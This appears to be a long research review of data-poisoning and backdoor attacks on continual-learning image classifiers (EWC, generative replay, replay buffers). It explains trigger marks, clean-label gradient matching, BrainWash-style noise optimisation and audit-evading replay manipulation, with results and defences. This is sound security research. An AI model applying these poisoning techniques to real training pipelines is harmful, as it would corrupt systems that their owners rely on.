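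A penalty may also protect a faint mark less than a bright one. The derivative for a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel, and EWC squares that derivative to estimate the weight's importance. All else being equal, a pixel at 0.03 gives the weight less than a thousandth of the importance that a white pixel would. Other parameters could make up for this, since the frame has many pixels and its effect also passes through later layers.

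The attacker also has to deliver the mark at test time, which is harder when the mark is faint. Umer and Polikar give the example of a stop sign with an invisible tag that makes a car read it as a speed limit sign. A brightness change of 0.03 is about 8 steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Shadows, camera noise or compression could easily swamp a change that small. The attack is more plausible when the attacker can submit digital images directly, such as uploads to a classification service. Invisibility may also be a weakness, which the defence in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* is meant to exploit.

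### From digits to photographs

Umer and Polikar didn't attack EWC or related methods on split MNIST in the domain-incremental scenario, reasoning that these methods fail there even without an attack. This is consistent with the 2020 split MNIST results because, according to their later description, those came from a task-incremental test, and EWC does well in that scenario.

Their 2022 paper tests the attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, but only with generative replay. On CIFAR-10 they used a frame at 1% strength, and in both collections they poisoned 1% of the last task's data. Deep generative replay's accuracy on Task 1 fell from 81% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 14% on SVHN. The attack success rates were 99% and 98%, which resolves the doubt about two-answer tasks for these experiments by showing that the model was giving the answer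 the attacker had chosen.

This attacker had the extra advantage of marking pictures from Task 1 and hiding them in the data for the last task, which required examples of the classes that the model was to misjudge. The attacks on EWC and its relatives used pictures from the later tasks. We therefore can't tell from the CIFAR-10 and SVHN results how well a mark learned from unrelated pictures would carry over to earlier photographs, or whether EWC would resist it.

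### What shared labels contribute

Umer and Polikar say that the attack on earlier tasks is possible in the domain-incremental scenario because the set of output labels stays fixed. To see why this helps, write the network's score for class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer's response to the picture and $w_c$ is the set of output weights for that class. (This leaves out a constant for each class, which the mark doesn't affect.) Adding the mark changes $h(x)$ by some amount $\Delta h$. A marked picture of class $c$ ends up with a higher score for 0 than for $c$ if

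$$(w_0 - w_c)\cdot\Delta h \;>\; (w_c - w_0)\cdot h(x)$$

The right-hand side is the correct answer's lead before the attacker added the mark. Training on the poisoned task makes the left-hand side large. If all tasks share the same outputs, the model uses the same $w_0$ and $w_c$ for Task 1 pictures as for Task 5 pictures, so a push towards 0 learned in Task 5 also applies in Task 1. For this to happen, the mark only has to change the hidden layer in a similar way for both kinds of picture, which is much more likely with rotated digits than with shuffled ones.

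In van de Ven and Tolias's task-incremental version, each task has its own output units, and Task 1's units are inactive during training on a later task. The poisoned data therefore don't directly affect the scores for Task 1. But the tasks still share hidden layers, so the mark can change the input to Task 1's output units. A large enough change can make the answers wrong without necessarily pushing them towards the label the attacker intended. This is another reason to be careful with the 54% on split MNIST.

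An independent study, *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), suggests that separate outputs do not stop the damage. The researchers tested eleven continual learning methods with van de Ven's published code, mostly on a permuted MNIST stream of ten tasks. Their trigger was a visible checkerboard of 6 by 6 pixels in the top left corner. They poisoned either the first or the last task, then tested marked pictures from all ten. Of the five representative methods they examined in the task-incremental scenario, four suffered large losses, on other tasks as well as the poisoned one. The exception was context-dependent gating, which switches off a random part of the hidden layers for each task. This separates the tasks inside the network as well as at the output, so they share fewer units through which a mark learned in one can affect another.

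Poisoning affected later tasks more than earlier ones. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task under deep generative replay, accuracy on marked pictures from all the later tasks fell to nearly zero, but when they poisoned the last task, accuracy on marked pictures from earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. They suggest that a model that has already learned a task from clean data can better resist the trigger, because continual learning methods are designed to preserve earlier knowledge. If the trigger comes first, the model learns to rely on it from the start, and the same methods then preserve that reliance.

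This makes it harder to attack a task the model has already learned cleanly, as Umer and colleagues did. Their weak single-task result on permuted MNIST agrees with the backward results of Zhong and colleagues. Their nearly complete success on rotation MNIST is probably due largely to the similarity of the tasks.

The forward attack needed very little poison. With EWC in the domain-incremental scenario, marking 0.1% of the first task's images (about 60) reduced average accuracy on marked images across all ten tasks to 14.48%, about 80 points lower than without an attack.

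An attacker who can reach several tasks can also spread the poison across them. Zhong and colleagues marked 1% of the images in each of Tasks 2, 5 and 8 and did at least as much damage as with 5% in a single task, using 40% fewer marked images. They also split the trigger, putting only a two-row strip of the checkerboard in each poisoned task, so somebody inspecting any one task would see only part of the pattern. The full checkerboard still worked at test time. They calculate that an attacker with a 30% chance of poisoning each of ten tasks has a 97% chance of poisoning at least one, since $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. This assumes the chances are independent, which they wouldn't be if, say, the owner checked every supplier in the same way.

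The same kinds of attack worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but were weaker. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the methods forget both the trigger and the photographs because they all retain little on such hard streams. If so, a better continual learning method could be easier to attack. But the comparison changes the pictures, the tasks and the methods all at once, so it can't isolate forgetting as the cause.

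## Poison that makes a model forget earlier tasks

An attacker who only wants a model to forget an old task doesn't need a trigger or false labels. Changing the pixels of the new task's images can be enough, if training on them overwrites what the model learned before. The model then fails on ordinary images from the old tasks, whereas a backdoored model fails only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't have to do anything after training, but an owner who has clean test images from the old tasks can detect the damage.

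### How new data can erase an old skill

When a network takes one training step on a new task, its loss on an old task changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients of the two losses. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the gradients point in roughly the same direction, a step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one. If they point in opposite directions, the step raises the old loss. The attacker alters the new images to make this more likely.

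The approximation is of little use for a network that has just learned the old task well, because $g_{\text{old}}$ is then close to zero. The old loss still rises as the parameters move away from their old values, slowly at first and then faster, and much more steeply in some directions than in others. EWC's penalty estimates this steepness one parameter at a time, so it misses combinations of changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. The penalty also has no effect on the first step of a new task, because every parameter still has its old value. The attackers described below don't know EWC's importance scores, so they can't target these gaps deliberately. They look for changes that harm the old task and rely on the penalty being too weak to prevent them.

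### From flipped labels to altered pixels

The bluntest way to reverse an old skill is to slip old images with wrong labels into the new task, as Li and Ditzler did in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022). Suppose a task has two classes and the network gives an image's true label a probability of $p$. Flipping the label changes that image's gradient to

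$$g_{\text{flipped}} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\; g_{\text{true}}$$

When $p = 0.99$, the mislabeled image pushes the parameters 99 times as hard as the correctly labeled one would, in the opposite direction. So a few false labels can undo a skill the network had learned very well.

Li and Ditzler trained a network to classify digits, then items of clothing, then handwritten characters, with ten classes in each task. With EWC and no attack, the network finished with 66.7% accuracy on the digits. When they added mislabeled digits to the later tasks at a rate of 10%, accuracy fell to 4.8%. Guessing would have scored about 10%, so the network had learned wrong answers as well as forgetting the right ones.

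Digits in a collection of clothing pictures would be conspicuous, though. Li and Ditzler therefore looked for altered clothing pictures, with correct labels, that would have the same effect on training. They changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, to bring the two sides of this condition as close together as possible:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{new}} + \delta,\; y_{\text{new}}) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{old}},\; y_{\text{false}})$$

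The left side is the gradient from a new image with added noise $\delta$ and its correct label. The right side is the gradient from an old image with a false label. If they match, a training step on a slightly grainy image of a shirt labeled "shirt" moves the parameters in the same way as a step on an image of a 7 labeled "2".

The imitation was much weaker than the original. With 20% of the later tasks' images altered, accuracy on the digits fell to 50.5%, while accuracy on the other two tasks changed by less than a point. One likely reason is that Li and Ditzler matched only the direction of the gradients and not their length, so the altered pictures lacked the extra force that false labels get from a confident network. (The paper gives identical figures for EWC and online EWC at 20%, down to the margins of error, so one set is probably a copying mistake. At 15%, where the figures differ,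 accuracy on the digits was 53.3% and 55.1%.)

On rotated digits, the poison also reduced accuracy on a neighboring task. With synaptic intelligence, poisoning 20% of the later images cut accuracy on the first task from 59.0% to 44.8%, and on the second from 69.6% to 61.2%.

This attacker has to know the network's current parameters, the new task's data and real data from the old task. Han and colleagues published an attack in 2023 that also lowers accuracy on one chosen old task, and they tested it with EWC and synaptic intelligence on variants of MNIST. Pawlak and colleagues list this attack as needing access to the model and to the data of several tasks.

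In a follow-up, *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) asked how much of this access the attacker needs. In the white-box attack, the easiest case, the attacker has the victim's model. In the black-box attack, the hardest, the attacker knows neither the model's parameters nor its architecture, and trains a substitute network on a separate sample of the old task's data. Liu and Ditzler also prepared the poison against a range of parameter settings, so that it would keep working as the network changed during training. The table shows accuracy on the first task of rotation MNIST after they poisoned 5% of the data in the last two of five tasks.

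| Method | No attack | White-box | Black-box | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Online EWC | 64.8% | 52.3% | 59.2% | 32.4% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| Deep generative replay | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |

(The last row comes from a different kind of network and a tighter limit on the noise, so the table doesn't rank the methods.)

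The clean-label attack works, but its effect is modest. Without access to the model, the attacker lowered EWC's accuracy by less than 4 points, and the margins of error overlap with those for clean data. At a poison rate of 1%, even the white-box result for EWC isn't clearly different from no attack. Photographs were even harder to attack. On split CIFAR-10 with generative replay, poisoning 3% of the data lowered accuracy on the first task from 78.3% to about 75% or 76%. The attack was strongest on split MNIST with generative replay, where access to the model made little difference. Poisoning 1% of the data reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 71.9% with access and 72.5% without it.

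The clean-label attack has a weaker effect, but it can be harder to detect. Liu and Ditzler tested filters that discard the most unusual training images. On a small set of images of zeros and ones, 1% of them poison, removing the 5% of images farthest from their class average caught 98.5% of the flipped-label images but only 7.8% of the clean-label ones. Discarding 5% at random would have caught about 5%. On CIFAR-10, a different filter that used the network's internal features caught 57.7% of the clean-label poison, also by discarding 5% of the data.

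### Choosing the noise by simulating the victim

All of these attacks use real images from the task that the attacker wants the model to forget. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, CVPR 2024) removes that requirement. Its attacker has the victim's current model and the images for the next task, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which continual learning method the victim uses.

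The attacker first uses model inversion to reconstruct substitutes for the old data from the model. Model inversion adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the model assigns it to a chosen old class. Extra loss terms keep the image smooth and keep its statistics inside the network close to those stored during earlier training. An attacker who holds the model can therefore approximate the old images even if the owner uses an exemplar-free method and has deleted them. Without those images, the owner can't easily repair the model.

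The attacker then chooses the noise by solving one optimization problem inside another:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\big(\tilde{\theta}(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \tilde{\theta}(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta;\; x + \delta,\; y), \qquad |\delta| \le \epsilon$$

The part after "where" describes the victim, which trains on the new images $x$ with added noise $\delta$ and correct labels $y$, and ends up with parameters $\tilde{\theta}(\delta)$. The outer part describes the attacker, who picks the noise that makes those parameters do worst on the reconstructed old images, without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The victim minimizes its loss as usual and never trains on an old image with a wrong label, but the noise leads it to parameters that do badly on the old images.

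Abbasi and colleagues call this attacker "reckless", because the noise may also ruin the model's performance on the new task. A "cautious" attacker expects the owner to check the new task, and maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\big(\tilde{\theta}(\delta)\big) - \eta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}\big(\tilde{\theta}(\delta);\; x,\; y\big)$$

The second term measures the loss on clean images from the new task, and $\eta$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping that loss low.

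Solving either problem exactly would mean training the victim to completion for every candidate noise pattern. Abbasi and colleagues instead simulate a single training step each time, using ordinary training without a penalty like EWC's. The noise they find with this rough simulation still has to work when the real victim trains in full.

They tested it on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with five regularization-based methods: EWC, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), Riemannian Walk (RWalk), and the newer AFEC and ANCL. The datasets were CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, each split into ten tasks, and Tiny ImageNet, split into twenty. The model learned every task but the last from clean data, and the attacker then altered the last task's data. Each task had its own output layer, so any forgetting had to come from changes in the shared layers. The table shows backward transfer on CIFAR-100, in percentage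 points, with random noise of the same maximum strength for comparison.

| Method | Clean | Random, 0.1 | Reckless, 0.1 | Random, 0.3 | Cautious, 0.3 | Reckless, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 | −5.1 | −12.6 | −12.2 | −24.7 | −29.1 |
| AFEC | −2.9 | −3.6 | −8.8 | −14.4 | −24.2 | −24.6 |
| ANCL | −0.1 | −0.2 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −30.4 |
| MAS | −1.8 | −1.8 | −6.4 | −9.6 | −22.8 | −17.9 |
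| RWalk | −6.0 | −5.1 | −14.5 | −25.5 | −32.5 | −21.6 |

The results at 0.1 are better evidence that the optimization matters than the more dramatic results at 0.3. At 0.1, random noise caused EWC no extra forgetting, while the reckless attack more than doubled EWC's forgetting. The reckless attack also caused more forgetting than random noise at this level for all five methods on all three datasets. At 0.3, random noise alone accounts for 7 of the 24 points of extra forgetting in EWC, and it did more harm to RWalk than the reckless attack did.

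The cautious attack sometimes caused more forgetting than the reckless one, as it did here for MAS and RWalk. It did so in 9 of the 30 comparisons across datasets and noise levels. This is also odd, because the reckless attacker can choose from the same noise and has only one goal, so an exact solution to its problem would cause at least as much forgetting. The one-step approximation probably explains some of these reversals, and chance may explain others, since the results come without margins of error.

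### How specific the effect is to BrainWash

Abbasi and colleagues also tried three older poisoning methods against EWC on CIFAR-100, none of them designed to cause forgetting. One, Unlearnable Examples, adds noise meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from the images. It produced a backward transfer of −21.4, and the other two produced −19.4 and −22.9, compared with −29.1 for BrainWash. So a large part of the forgetting at this strength seems to come from training on badly distorted data of almost any kind. Targeting the old tasks adds perhaps 6 to 10 points here.

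The reconstructed images worked as well as real ones. In a separate test on EWC, accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 28.8 points with the reconstructions, 28.2 with real old data, and 5.2 without poison. Cruder reconstructions, made without the extra terms for smoothness and stored statistics, still caused a drop of 23.6 points. A plausible reason is that the substitutes only have to depend on the same parameters as the old images, not look like them.

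A stronger penalty gave little protection. Abbasi and colleagues trained EWC models with a range of values of $\lambda$, which the attacker didn't know, and the attack increased forgetting at every value. Raising $\lambda$ above its best setting weakened the attack slightly but reduced the model's general performance by much more. Against Pawlak and colleagues' blurred images, a stronger penalty in LwF increased the damage to past tasks.

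The choice of network made a bigger difference. With ANCL on CIFAR-100, the reckless attack at 0.3 added about 30 points of forgetting to ResNet-18 but only about 11 to RegNetX. This test shows that the attack isn't limited to ResNet-18, but the gap between the two networks is too large to support the conclusion Abbasi and colleagues draw from it, that the attack doesn't depend on the architecture.

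The attack was also somewhat weaker later in the stream. When the researchers split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks, EWC lost 17.5 points on earlier tasks if they poisoned the tenth task and 14.0 if they poisoned the twentieth. They attribute the difference to one poisoned task making up a smaller share of the whole stream. But the victim trains only on the poisoned task during that step, however many clean tasks came before. Another possible explanation is that EWC's penalties had accumulated over more tasks and held the parameters more firmly.

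The attack also has some effect on replay. Abbasi and colleagues tested two replay methods, each with 1,000 stored images, in the class-incremental scenario. For plain experience replay, backward transfer fell from −18.9 to −23.1, or to −27.7 if the attacker could read the stored images.

### What the attacker needs and what the owner would see

BrainWash requires access to the model but not to old data, while the black-box version of PACOL requires old data but not the model. Neither shows that an attacker with no access to either can target old tasks. Pawlak and colleagues' data supplier was in that position, and could only blur images without knowing whether it would work. Access to the model is realistic in federated learning, or if the owner publishes each version's weights. It is much less realistic if the model stays on a company's servers and customers see only its answers.

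The BrainWash attacker also controls a lot of data. In the main experiments, the attacker supplies the entire last task and alters every image in it. That task is 10% of the stream on CIFAR-100 and 5% on Tiny ImageNet. In another experiment, with five tasks, Abbasi and colleagues poisoned different shares of the last task. Forgetting grew with both the share poisoned and the strength of the noise, and they report that a small share still caused forgetting.

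A person who looked at the images would probably notice noise of 0.3, which is ten times the change in Umer and Polikar's faint frame. Noise of 0.1 is less obvious but could still show up as grain. Clean labels hide the attack only from someone who checks the labels without looking closely at the images.

An owner who has clean images to test on can also detect the attack from the model's accuracy on the new task. For EWC on CIFAR-100, that accuracy fell from 68.3% to 25.5% under the reckless attack at 0.3 and to 42.2% under the cautious one. An owner who knew roughly what score to expect would investigate either drop. Even at 0.1, the cautious attack on EWC lowered accuracy on the new task by 9.5 points and added only 4.3 points of forgetting per old task. The cautious attack was nearly useless against ANCL, since it lowered accuracy on the new task by about 20 points and added less than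 one point of forgetting.

The attacker does better in other cases. With RWalk on Tiny ImageNet, cautious noise of 0.1 lowered backward transfer from −14.1 to −25.9, while accuracy on the new task fell only from 40.6% to 38.8%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on either. An owner who checked only the new task would probably have accepted that update, and might accept a much worse one if the validation images came from the same poisoned delivery.

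### Newer methods and larger models

Later work attacks methods that retain old skills better than penalties do, with mixed results. Kluss and Bunzel tested their attacks on two replay methods (iCaRL and ER-ACE) and on DER, which adds a new feature extractor at every step and freezes the old ones. They perturbed the images of one CIFAR-10 class at a time and assumed the attacker knew the model and the method. One form of perturbation increased forgetting in the two replay methods in more than 60% of the training steps but did not make DER forget, as one would expect from its frozen extractors. Their image-swapping attack increased forgetting in all three, so freezing isn't complete protection.

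Another of their perturbations appeared to reduce forgetting to below zero on average for all three methods, but it still harmed the model. Researchers measure forgetting from the accuracy a model reaches just after learning a task, and the poison had already lowered accuracy on the altered classes by up to 70%, which left little to forget. The same problem affects backward transfer whenever the poisoned task is one of the earlier ones, so a fair comparison should also report the accuracy the model first reached on each task.

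Some recent attacks slow learning in general rather than targeting old tasks, such as those Hu and Duan ran on EWC and iCaRL with streams of 100 tasks. Replay also gives attackers other ways to force forgetting. For example, the insider in *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) changes only which stored examples the model practices on, not the data itself.

Abbasi and colleagues motivate their attack partly by the prospect of updating models with billions of parameters, but ResNet-18 has only about 11 million. Large pretrained models may behave differently, particularly under prompt-based continual learning, which usually keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only small sets of extra inputs, called prompts. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) shows that such systems are a target for backdoors, but backdoors have a different aim from making a model forget. To make a prompt-based system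 forget, an attacker would have to corrupt the prompts or the way the system chooses among them, since new training data can't change the frozen network.

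## How replaying old data spreads or dilutes poison

Replay keeps training the network on old tasks, using either original images from a small memory, called a buffer, or imitations from a second network, called a generator. In the version that Umer and Polikar attacked, the network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

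where $T$ is the number of tasks so far, including the current one. During the fifth task, the new data get a fifth of the weight and the replayed data get the rest. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of the new images, the poison gets only about 0.2% of the total weight. But if poison gets into the replayed data, it moves to the second term, whose weight grows with every task.

Giving poisoned examples a small weight protects the model only if other examples contradict them. In the bait attack, the sharp pictures in Pawlak and colleagues' clean memory contradicted the poison. A clean memory can't counter a backdoor this way because none of its images contains the trigger, so the model never sees evidence that the trigger is meaningless.

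### One poisoned image in a buffer

Many methods fill the buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every image seen so far the same chance of being in it. Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, describe the resulting buffer as a snapshot of the incoming tasks. Poisoned images are as likely to be kept as clean ones, so if 1% of the images so far are poisoned, about 1% of the buffer will be too.

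Suppose the buffer holds $M$ images and the network replays $R$ of them at random in each training step. Over $S$ later steps, an image that stays in the buffer comes up about

$$S \times \frac{R}{M}$$

times. The default settings in Sharshar and colleagues' experiments give realistic numbers: a buffer of 500 images, 50 of them replayed per step alongside 64 new ones, and 10 passes over each task. A task in split CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images, so one pass takes 157 steps and the whole task takes 1,570. The network sees an image that never enters the buffer 10 times, all during the image's own task. An image from the first task that stays in the buffer comes up another 157 times in each later task, or 628 times over four tasks.

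Most stored images don't last that long, because new ones replace them. An image in the buffer at the end of Task 1 has a one-in-two chance of still being there after Task 2 and a one-in-five chance after Task 5. Allowing for this, the average is about 250 extra viewings.

If the attacker poisoned 100 of the first task's images, about five would be in the buffer when that task ended. The network would train on the 100 images 1,000 times in total during Task 1, and on those five about 1,250 more times in total afterwards. Replay would therefore more than double the exposure to the poison, but the poisoned share of the buffer would fall from 1% to about 0.2% as clean tasks arrived.

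Seeing the same few images hundreds of times encourages a network to memorize them. In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) made small random changes to images from the first task and measured how well the network's answers held up. From this they could partly tell which images were in the buffer, and smaller buffers made it easier. But a network could memorize five marked images without learning a trigger that works on new ones, so we can't predict whether a backdoor would survive from the viewing count alone.

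### Poison that the generator never replays

Umer and Polikar argued in 2021 that generative replay naturally defends against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because the network keeps training on clean imitations of the old task's data. An informed attacker can get around this by hiding marked, falsely labeled images from the old task in a later task's data, as in the attacks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The network then trains on correctly labeled imitations without the mark and falsely labeled originals with it. These don't conflict, so the network learns what the attacker intended, which is to answer normally unless the mark is present.

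In the 2022 experiments, the attacker poisoned 1% of the data in the last task only, so the generator never replayed the marked images, and all the poison entered through the $1/T$ term. The researchers tested two forms of deep generative replay. The ordinary form gives each imitation a single label, while the form with distillation gives it the previous network's probabilities for every class. The table shows accuracy on Task 1 before and after the attack. As in the EWC tests, every Task 1 image carried the faint frame after the attack, except images from the false label's own class.

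| Stream | Scenario | Ordinary replay | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST | Domain-incremental | 95% → 11% | 97% → 11% |
| Split MNIST | Domain-incremental | 96% → 46% | 98% → 45% |
| Split SVHN | Domain-incremental | 63% → 14% | 55% → 15% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Domain-incremental | 81% → 40% | 80% → 34% |
| Rotation MNIST | Class-incremental | 73% → 8% | 80% → 10% |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | 84% → 43% | 95% → 44% |

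The 45% accuracy on split MNIST is evidence that the attacker controlled the network's predictions, although Umer and Polikar describe it as essentially random guessing. Task 1 contains zeros and ones, and only the ones carried the frame. Zeros make up about 46% of the Task 1 test images, so a network that called every framed 1 a 0 would score about 46%. Distillation gave no protection. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% with distillation, slightly higher than without it. Umer and Polikar did not attack those two datasets in the class-incremental scenario, where generative replay fails even on clean data.

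Poisoning more tasks made almost no difference. When the attacker poisoned Tasks 2 to 5 in the 2021 experiments, ordinary replay's accuracy on marked rotation MNIST images fell to 11.6% in the domain-incremental scenario, compared with 11% when only Task 5 was poisoned. The generator in the 2021 experiments also trained on marked images, but fresh ones arrived with each poisoned task, so we can't tell whether it learned to draw the frame.

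### A generator that loses the mark

*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes an attack that depends on what a generator does with a mark. The attacker wants the network to learn each task well, so that the owner suspects nothing, and then to forget it. The network must fail on ordinary images, without any mark at test time.

The attacker marks some images and gives them false labels. The classifier learns an ordinary backdoor and still does well on unmarked images. Meanwhile, a generator learns to imitate the same poisoned data, and one of two things can happen when it replays them during the next task:

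- If it copies the marks, the classifier relearns the same backdoor and remains accurate on unmarked images, so the attack fails.
- If it loses the marks but keeps the false labels, the classifier trains on ordinary-looking images with wrong labels and unlearns the old task.

A fixed white square doesn't work because generators copy it easily, and they copied even a colored shape in a random position easily. Kang and colleagues therefore used a network that produces a different mark for each image, based on the image's content. When 90% of the training images had these marks, only about 40% of the generated images did. With the fixed square, the percentage of marked images was nearly the same in the training and generated images.

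In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned every task, adding a mark and a false label to a quarter of the images. The attacker gave another 15% a mark designed for a different image but kept their true labels, which taught the classifier that a mark works only on the image it was designed for. On split MNIST, accuracy on each new task was close to 100%, then fell to around 25% once the network moved on to the next task. On split CIFAR-10, it fell to zero. In a stream of clothing pictures followed by digits, final accuracy on the clothing was 66% with clean replay, 17% under attack and 14% with no replay, so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of replay.

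This takes far more poison than Umer and Polikar's backdoor. When Kang and colleagues reduced both shares to 5%, accuracy on past split MNIST tasks stayed above 70%. In another test at the same rates, accuracy fell from 90% to 35% when the attacker prepared the poison on a network with a different architecture from the victim's. Kang and colleagues don't explain why the attack did more damage when the attacker knew less about the victim's network. The gap suggests that the results vary a good deal with the networks involved.

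The false labels may also be only a partial explanation. Kang and colleagues report that the poison lowered the quality of the generated images, which could harm the network separately from the labels. Using a classifier trained on clean digits, they estimated that 24% of the replayed images had the wrong label, but only about 5 of those 24 percentage points were swaps between the two digits of one task, such as a 0 labeled 1. If the attacker drew each false label from the same task, as the algorithm in the paper implies, faithful copying would have produced mostly such swaps. Many of the other errors may be distorted images that the classifier misread.

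The attack also depends on how replayed images get their labels. Kang and colleagues used generators that take a label and draw an image to match, so a false pairing can last as long as the generator does. In the version that Umer and Polikar attacked, the generator draws each imitation first, and the previous classifier then labels it. That classifier is still accurate on unmarked images, so it would probably correct an imitation that had lost its mark, but it would give the false label again to one that had kept it. Relabeling might therefore weaken Kang and colleagues' attack while helping an ordinary backdoor persist, but they didn't test this.

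### Changing only what the model rehearses

*Amnesia* (Sharshar and colleagues, June 2026) describes an insider who controls only which stored images the network replays at each step, for example by compromising the service that selects them. The attacker doesn't alter any image or label in the buffer. They can read the stored labels and a log of the network's recent loss on each image, but can't see the model's parameters or change the incoming data.

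The attack also has to pass an audit. The number of replayed images stays fixed, and the mix of classes must stay close to the mix in the buffer. The attacker chooses the replay mix $p$ by solving

$$\max_p \sum_c u_c\, p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p, p_0) \le \delta$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the replayed images, $u_c$ is a harm score based on the network's recent losses on that class, and $p_0$ is the mix of classes in the buffer. $D$ measures the difference between the replayed mix and the buffer's mix, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the audit allows. One version of the attack uses total variation for $D$, which is the share of images that would have to change class to make the two mixes match. The second version uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives smoother changes. Within each class, the attacker favors images with high loss.

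Sharshar and colleagues tested plain experience replay (ER) and three refinements. ER-ACE limits how much new data disturb the scores for old classes, DER++ also stores the network's past outputs, and SCR trains the network to group images of the same class. The table shows final accuracy under the Kullback–Leibler version.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
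|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 50.4% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 20.3% |
| SCR | 59.6% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 21.5% |
| DER++ | 64.0% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| ER-ACE | 65.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 23.3% |

For ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, backward transfer fell from −15.2 to −56.9. The drops were similar on Tiny ImageNet and on CORe50, a set of pictures of 50 objects. The total variation version often did somewhat more damage but was easier to detect.

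These effects are large for such a restricted attacker, and the paper's explanation doesn't quite fit its measurements. With 50 replayed images, moving one image from one class to another uses 20% of the allowed total variation. But in the ER-ACE test on CIFAR-10, 95% of steps used no more than about 4% of the allowed amount. The class mix can hardly have changed in those steps, so much of the damage may come from which images were chosen within each class.

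Tests of the attack's two parts are also puzzling. Favoring high-loss images without the limit on the class mix raised accuracy to 68.6%. Applying the limit without any preference for harmful classes lowered accuracy to between 45% and 47%, although the formula implies that this should leave the buffer's mix unchanged. Still, the experiments suggest that checking a buffer's contents isn't enough if someone else controls which samples are drawn from it.

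### When the buffer contains errors

Research on accidental labeling mistakes gives the most direct evidence of what a contaminated buffer does. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) trained networks with ordinary replay on streams in which up to 60% of the labels were wrong. These networks forgot the first task much faster than networks trained on correct labels. Kim and colleagues suspected that the buffer was the cause, but the incoming data had wrong labels too, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

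Bonicelli and colleagues measured the effect of false labels in the buffer alone by changing labels only as images entered it. Using DER++ on CIFAR-100, they replaced labels at random with others from the same task. Final accuracy was 37.1% with no changes, 36.1% when each label had a 1% chance of being changed, 31.4% at 10% and 28.7% at 25%. (The paper prints these rates as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.25%, but they are presumably probabilities, since 0.25% of a 500-image buffer would be about one image.) Random errors at the 1% rate did little harm, probably because they push the model toward different mistakes and correct examples outnumber them. An attacker can choose false labels that all push the model toward the same mistake.

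Replay also makes mislabeled images harder to find. Filters often flag images with a high loss, since a network usually learns correctly labeled images first. Millunzi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong and found that constant replay erased this difference in loss, because the network learned the stored mislabeled images as thoroughly as the correct ones. When they paused replay in every other pass over the data, the loss on mislabeled images rose sharply while the loss on correct ones stayed low. They used the pauses to clean the buffer, and their full method improved accuracy by an average of 4.71 points over existing loss-based filters.

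The same method may not catch a backdoor, because it relies on the network forgetting isolated mistakes quickly. In a backdoor attack, many mislabeled images share one simple trigger pattern, which the network may not forget as quickly. An owner would do better to check images before they enter the buffer, since replay preserves old skills when the buffer is clean but also repeatedly trains the network on any false labels stored there.

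## Whether a planted error survives later training

Umer and Polikar concluded that a continual learner's ability to retain knowledge can harm it, because the model also retains what it learned from false data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, by Guo, Kumar and Tourani, reports nearly the opposite result, that ordinary backdoors planted in the first task wear off as the model learns later tasks.

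Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on split CIFAR-10 with learning without forgetting (LwF) and planted three standard backdoors in Task 1. BadNets used a fixed patch and a false label, the second backdoor used a trigger that varied from picture to picture, and the third, a clean-label backdoor, used a faint trigger with correct labels. For an example picture of a dog, heat maps of the pixels that influenced the answer centered on the trigger after Task 1. After two or three more tasks, they centered on the dog's face, and the network again classified the picture correctly. Under deep generative replay, the clean-label backdoor stopped working in this test at Task 2, BadNets at Task 3 and the varying trigger at Task 4.

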